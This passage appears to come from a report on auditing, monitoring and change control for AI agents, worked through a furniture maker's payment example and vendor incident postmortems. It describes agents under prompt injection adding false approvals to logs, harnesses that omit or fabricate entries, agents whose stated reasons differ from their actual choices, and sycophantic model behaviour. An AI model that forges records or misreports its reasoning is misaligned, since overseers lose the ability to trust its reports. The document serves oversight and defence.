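After the developer's edit, the fingerprint calculated from entry 3 no longer matches the stored h(3). If the developer replaces h(3) as well, h(4) no longer matches, because it was calculated from the old h(3). The developer would have to replace every later fingerprint too. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that also numbers its entries. When someone checks the chain, the system reports the first break and whether it comes from a missing number, a wrong link or an altered entry.

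A developer who controls the whole log can still recalculate every fingerprint after the edit and produce a consistent chain. Deleting the newest entries also leaves a valid chain. The firm can detect both if it keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint where the developer cannot change it. For example, it could email the fingerprint to its outside accountant every evening, which would protect all entries made up to then. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log under the operator's sole control still requires others to trust the operator.

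A standard may eventually make such logs easier to compare. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, for hash-chained records of agents' actions. The draft maps its records to the EU AI Act's article on logging.

### Missing and false entries

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them, but not that the entries are true or that none are missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents one such logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

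*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test of this weakness. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The test was small, but the result follows from the chain's design, which gives a false entry a valid fingerprint like any other.

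The paper also argues that an auditor who sees only the log cannot detect an unlogged payment. If the payment agent made a second payment and the harness never logged it, the remaining entries and fingerprints would be exactly the same as if the payment had not happened. This makes it easier to disprove a claim about an agent than to support it. One authentic record of an unapproved payment, together with a complete list of approvals, disproves the claim that the agent always asks first, but supporting the claim takes independent records that would have shown any violation.

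For payments, the bank statement is such a record. If the furniture maker compares the statement with the log every day, it will find any payment the log omits. Many other actions, such as reading a confidential file, leave no equivalent record outside the firm.

For the same reason, agents should not be able to write to the logs. An agent that had followed a prompt injection could add a false approval, and the chain would then protect that entry from later changes. The test of the 28 errors suggests that the firm should not rely solely on the harness either. The payment tool is a better place to write the entry, because every payment must pass through it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that checking each action before it ran took less than ten milliseconds and also produced tamper-evident records.

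### Monitoring and alerts

A log helps the firm explain the Alder payment afterwards, but real-time monitoring might have stopped it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) draws this distinction and proposes three ways to learn what agents are doing: identifiers that show which agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. It compares monitoring to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message without storing anyone's conversations. By then, some model providers offered business customers monitoring with little or no logging.

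Monitoring software has to judge an action immediately, so according to the paper it is best suited to clear rules, such as limits on tools or spending. Logs are better for detecting harm that appears slowly. For example, a hiring agent might screen applicants for months before anyone could see that it was treating one group unfairly.

The furniture maker could apply IMDA's monitoring methods, described earlier, and give each type of alert its own response.

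| Method | What triggers the alert | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The supplier number on the payment differs from the one on the order | Block the payment and tell the clerk |
| Threshold | The payment agent makes three blocked attempts within ten minutes | Withdraw the agent's access to payments until someone has investigated |
| Anomaly detection | A haulier that usually receives about €300 is due to receive €4,800 | Hold this payment and let the others continue |
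| Monitoring agent | The name on the invoice does not seem to match the recipient | Hold the payment and show the clerk both names |
| Comparison with the bank | The bank statement includes a payment that is missing from the log | Stop all payments and preserve the records |

A firm's response to an alert should depend on how often such alerts are false as well as on the possible harm. Suppose two of 1,000 payments are wrong, and an anomaly detector catches 90% of wrong payments but also flags 2% of correct ones. It will raise about 22 alerts, only about two of them real. The firm could reasonably hold 22 payments for a quick check, but not shut down the whole system 22 times. Checking payments against purchase orders should cause far fewer false alarms, so the firm can block mismatched payments automatically.

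An agent that monitors other agents can detect problems nobody wrote a rule for, such as two companies with similar names. But it may miss the same problems they do, and may read the same malicious PDF. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

Some problems appear only across a group of agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the example of many agents moving money or data at once and overloading a system, although each agent's behaviour looks normal. A threshold for each agent would miss this, so the firm also needs a threshold for their combined activity.

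### Volume and personal data

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can make agents record their own activities in detail, which arguably makes agents easier to follow than human workers. The drawback is the volume of records.

Much of the logged text is repeated, because a model has no memory between calls and the harness usually sends it the task's whole history each time. If a task takes 20 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the inputs come to 210,000 tokens (1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000), of which only 20,000 are new. The firm can save most of the space by storing each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards.

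Another way to save space is to keep only a sample of traces. If the furniture maker kept a random tenth, it would have a 90% chance of discarding the trace of the Alder payment. Keeping every trace that includes a payment and sampling the rest would be safer.

Detailed logs also contain personal data, such as a sole trader's bank details or a customer's complaint. OpenTelemetry recommends that live systems with large or sensitive records store the content separately and put only a reference in the trace. The firm can then control access to each separately. A manager might see weekly totals, an engineer might see traces without names, and an investigator might get the full record after giving a reason. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes similar levels of access, because detailed records of a personal agent can amount to surveillance of its user.

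A permanent log seems to conflict with a duty to delete personal data, and IMDA's framework does not resolve this. *aiAuthZ* (2026) offers a partial solution. Its chain covers only fingerprints of the content, so the firm can erase the encrypted content, still verify the chain, and keep the record that the agent made a certain decision.

This does not remove every trace of a person. The clerk's name may still be in the approval field, and someone could work out a short piece of data, such as a phone number, by calculating the fingerprint of every possible number until one matched. The firm could prevent that by adding a random secret to the data before calculating its fingerprint and erasing the secret later. Erasure can also make mistakes harder to investigate. If the firm deleted the search term in entry 3 after one month and Alder Timber complained after two, the firm could prove that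 a search took place but not explain the mistake.

### Tools that keep no records

The furniture maker's trace shows what the supplier search returned, but not why Alder Transport came first. If the accounting vendor runs the search tool and keeps no records, nobody may ever find out. The tool could also send data to another company without the furniture maker's log showing it.

The firm can at least record every request it sends and every answer it receives. To see what the vendor's system did in between, it needs the vendor's log and a way to match that log to its own. OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP let a request to an MCP server carry the trace identifier, so both companies can record the same identifier. Wang notes that this works only if each company's software supports it.

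The accounting vendor might later dispute what its search tool returned. *AUDITA* describes PeerReview, an earlier system in which computers signed their messages to one another and recorded them in tamper-evident logs. Witnesses could link a detected fault to the computer responsible, and the others could defend themselves against false accusations. If the vendor signed its search results, the furniture maker could prove that the list contained the right supplier, and the vendor could prove that the retrieval agent had chosen the wrong one.

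### Why an agent's explanation may be wrong

If the retrieval agent had also written "exact match found for Alder Timber" before it returned number 141, entry 3 would contradict that statement, because the agent searched only for "Alder" and number 141 belongs to another company. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend flagging such differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour.

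An explanation that fits the facts can also be wrong, because a model generates it as text, like any other output, and that text does not necessarily describe what led to the choice. If the agent had written "chose Alder Transport because it is the more recent supplier", the statement could be true about the dates even if the dates had no effect on the choice.

The firm can test an agent's explanation of its choice by changing the input. It could run the search step 20 times with Alder Transport first in the results and 20 times with Alder Timber first, keeping everything else the same. If the agent nearly always chose the first company, the order determined the choice, even if the agent gave another reason. The test requires the complete original input and the same model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

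### What agent products record

Many products would not give the furniture maker a trace like the one above. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents in their Index provided detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning. Another six summarized the agent's reasoning but did not provide detailed records of its tool calls. With one of those six, the firm might see the claim of an exact match but not the search that disproved it. Twelve products had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Public documents for many business products did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual tasks.

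Some products also make it hard to act on an alert. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent, but four that could run autonomously did not. On some business platforms, a customer responding to one suspicious payment would have to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

Other companies' logs may not show that an agent was involved. Only seven products published stable identifiers and network addresses that let a website recognise them, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify their origin.

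Some products have probably improved since the end of 2025, when the Index's coverage ends. A buyer can check by asking the vendor for the trace of a failed task and trying to find the cause of the failure from it.

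## Model and prompt updates that changed deployed systems

A trace of one payment can show which model and prompt the agent used, but not whether last week's update has made mistakes more common. AI companies have published detailed accounts of updates that made their products worse. They test far more than the furniture maker could, yet they learned of the problems partly from users' complaints.

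### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra signal of a good answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

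The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were positive.

The rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also admitted that it had not announced the update, which it had expected to be subtle. A business whose staff relied on ChatGPT therefore had no particular reason to check its answers that weekend.

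### Faults in the software that ran Claude, 2025

A model's answers can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, describes three faults in the company's serving software, which runs finished models and delivers their answers.

From 5 August, a routing fault sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got far worse service than others. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

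The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third appeared when engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a deeper bug that sometimes discarded the most likely next word.

Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Willison writes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints are often unfounded, which makes real ones easier to dismiss. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and decided to run them continuously on its live systems.

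### Three changes to Claude Code, 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, covers changes to its coding agent and related products.

| Change | In effect | Why tests did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default "effort", so the model reasoned for less time | 4 March to 7 April | They showed slightly worse results and much faster answers, which seemed a good trade |
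| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it |
| A system prompt line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | 16 to 20 April | The first set of tests found no loss; a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

Anthropic had told users about the lower effort setting. The bug was harder to find and had passed both human and automated code reviews. Claude kept working but lost its record of why it had chosen earlier steps, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Because the faults affected different users at different times, they looked like a single general decline. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable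 for complex engineering tasks".

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also removes lines one at a time to measure their effects, and releases changes gradually if they might make the model less capable. It plans to have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

### What a deployer could have noticed

The AMD executive, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing more than 234,000 tool calls, according to *Mystery solved* (2026). Few firms have that much data, but the furniture maker could track daily figures such as tokens and tool calls per task, failed calls and the clerk's corrections. Anthropic believes the reasoning bug also made customers use their allowances faster, so a jump in tokens per task in late March would have been a useful warning. A simple filter for unexpected alphabets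 could have caught the Thai characters.

Deployers could also have avoided some of the harm. Claude Code users could change the effort level, but most kept the new default. In the 2025 incident, customers who used Claude through Amazon were much less exposed to the routing fault, which affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there. The other two faults did not affect them. A firm with access to both Amazon's service and Anthropic's own could have compared them and switched. Suppliers' incident pages are also worth following, though Anthropic was still adding findings to *Model output quality* (2025) on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

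Sycophancy would have been harder to see in such numbers. The firm could test for it by asking the agent the same questions every week, including some that contain a false claim, such as that an unmatched invoice is safe to pay. If the agent suddenly agreed with more of the false claims, the firm would have reason to investigate.

### Fixed model versions and retirement dates

Suppliers often let customers request a particular version of a model. For example, OpenAI's "gpt-5-2025-08-07" names a dated version, while "gpt-5" is an alias that the supplier may point to different versions over time. Using the dated name lets a deployer control when its model changes.

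Fixed versions do not last, however. OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* give these minimum notice periods:

| Type of model | Minimum notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | 3 months | Coding models such as GPT-5.3-Codex |
| OpenAI, preview | Can be as short as 2 weeks | Models with "preview" in their names |
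| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |

OpenAI may retire a model sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Requests to a retired model fail. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation platform that workflows built on two Claude models would stop working that day. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude services they operate, so the date depends on where a firm buys the model.

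Judging by the dates in their names, the GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 versions will each have lasted about 15 or 16 months by the time they are retired. Even a firm that never wants to upgrade will have to change models roughly that often. Retirement frees computing capacity for newer models, but the deployer has to pay for testing the replacement. The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. A reply in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists GPT-5.5 as the recommended replacement for GPT-5, but OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol.

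While a fixed version lasts, much of the system around it can still change:

- The supplier may alter its serving software, as Anthropic did in 2025.
- A vendor may change its harness or system prompt, as in Claude Code.
- Tools may return different results. If the accounting software listed Alder Transport before Alder Timber after an update, the agent could start paying the wrong company.
- The data may change, for instance when a supplier adopts a new invoice layout.

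### A change process for a small firm

The furniture maker could handle changes in six steps:

1. Keep an inventory of every model version, prompt, tool, permission and setting, with the date of the last change and the person responsible. Anthropic's customers can export a list of the models each of their access keys uses.
2. Decide what triggers a review. Singapore's four types of trigger are a good start, to which the firm could add retirement notices and unexplained shifts in its daily numbers.
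3. Classify the change by the worst thing it could affect.
4. Run a regression test, which gives the old and new versions the same tasks to see whether anything has got worse. Set the pass mark before seeing the results.
5. Release the new version for a small share of the work, with lower payment limits.
6. Keep the old version ready for a rollback, and decide in advance which results would trigger one.

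Suppose someone adds one line to the invoice agent's prompt: "Keep approval requests under ten words." The agent might then shorten "Alder Timber" to "Alder", the same abbreviation that hid the wrong payment from the clerk in the earlier example. The firm should therefore classify even this cosmetic-looking edit as a change to an approval control. Software can check a few hundred test requests for the full supplier name, the amount and the invoice number. One clerk could then use the new prompt for a week, and restoring the old text would take minutes.

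Replacing the model needs more work because any part of the agent's behaviour may change. The firm should test matching, payments, refusals and resistance to hidden instructions, and check that its API requests still work. For example, Anthropic's newer models reject any non-default value for "temperature", a setting many developers use to control how much a model's answers vary, and its October 2026 API version removed the setting. After the tests, the new model could process live invoices alongside the old one for two weeks without being able to pay, and then handle 5% of small invoices. The firm can roll back only until the provider retires the old model, and doing so cannot recover money the new one has already sent.

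### How many test runs are enough

An agent's success rate varies by chance, so a small test can easily miss a real decline. Suppose the old version completes 95% of tasks and the new one only 90%. The firm might want an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the 5% level). The usual approximation for the number of runs of each version is:

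n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen level and power. With only 100 runs of each version, the firm would have about a 27% chance of detecting the same fall. Smaller declines need much larger tests:

| Success rate falls from 95% to | Runs needed of each version |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 430 |
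| 92% | About 1,060 |
| 94% | About 8,200 |

Small declines do happen when firms adopt newer models. Fronset's *A Newer Model Version Can Be Less Reliable on the First Attempt* reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a usable first answer in 97.8% of 5,793 attempts, compared with 98.5% of 22,204 for the older Sonnet 4.6. Fronset sells model-selection data and does not say what kind of work the attempts involved. A difference of that size would mean about 70 extra retries per 10,000 requests, and a test with 430 runs would usually miss it.

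The firm can reduce the number of invoices it needs by running both versions on the same ones and comparing the cases where they disagree. If, of all invoices, the new version failed on 6% that the old one got right and fixed 1% that the old one got wrong, about 220 invoices would be enough. But running 43 invoices ten times each is not equivalent to testing 430 different ones, because repeated runs of an invoice share its quirks.

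Ordinary tests are too small to detect rare, severe failures reliably. If the new version sent one payment in 1,000 to the wrong company, 430 runs would have only a 35% chance of including at least one such payment. The firm would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. Detecting an increase from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 would take about 23,500 runs of each version.

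A firm can make rare problems appear more often in its tests by including difficult cases, such as suppliers with similar names or PDFs with hidden instructions. But these tests find only failures that somebody thought to look for, and OpenAI had not thought to require a sycophancy test. Payments therefore still need limits outside the model.

### Pre-approved changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more formal way to handle updates. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, it can ask for approval of planned changes together with the device. The plan has three parts:

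- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with acceptance criteria set in advance;
- an assessment of its benefits and risks.

For example, the maker of software that examines skin lesions might plan to retrain it on pictures from more types of camera. The company could release the new version without another submission if it met the criteria. If the company released a version that failed them, the FDA could seize the product or seek a court order. Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that changes outside the plan may still need a new submission. Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the FDA wants only a limited number of specific changes in each plan.

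The furniture maker can adopt parts of this without a regulator. Someone other than the author of a change could approve the pass mark before the test. The FDA also wants test data to be independent of the training data, and the firm could similarly test on invoices that nobody looked at while writing the prompt. But fixed criteria would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, which did well on the tests OpenAI had chosen. A change plan should therefore also let an experienced tester halt a release that has passed.

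The FDA's approach suits changes that manufacturers make themselves, but it is harder to apply when a device depends on another company's language model. Planned changes under the EU's AI Act are similarly hard to define for a model that does not yet exist. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes no policy. It includes pre-approved plans among its options, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and discusses how manufacturers could detect changes to outside models. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) lists repeated tests against preset thresholds and clinicians' review of samples among the possible checks. In September MedTech Dive reported that no device on the US market yet used generative AI in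 a regulated way, so the plans are unproven for such systems.

### Urgent fixes and forced replacements

Careful review takes time, and delaying updates has its own risks. A firm that installed every Claude Code release two weeks late could have skipped the harmful prompt line, which lasted only four days. But it would have installed the reasoning bug on 9 April, one day before Anthropic released the fix.

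When an update closes a security hole that attackers already know about, the delay matters more and the firm needs a faster route. It could run a short set of critical tests, install the fix the same day with lower payment limits, and complete the full regression test within a week. If the fix breaks something, a rollback would reopen the hole, so it is safer to switch off the affected tool and do that work by hand. The firm should reserve this route for security fixes, or staff will start to label ordinary updates urgent.

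When a provider retires a model, the firm knows the deadline but may have little time to switch. The 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5 includes Christmas and, for many companies, the end of the financial year. A firm will have more choice if it starts testing new models when they come out and keeps one approved replacement ready. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date, but this is unlikely to suit a small firm.

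If no replacement has passed by the deadline, the furniture maker should narrow the agent's job instead of lowering the pass mark. The new model could match invoices and draft payments, and the clerk would make the payments until the agent passes.
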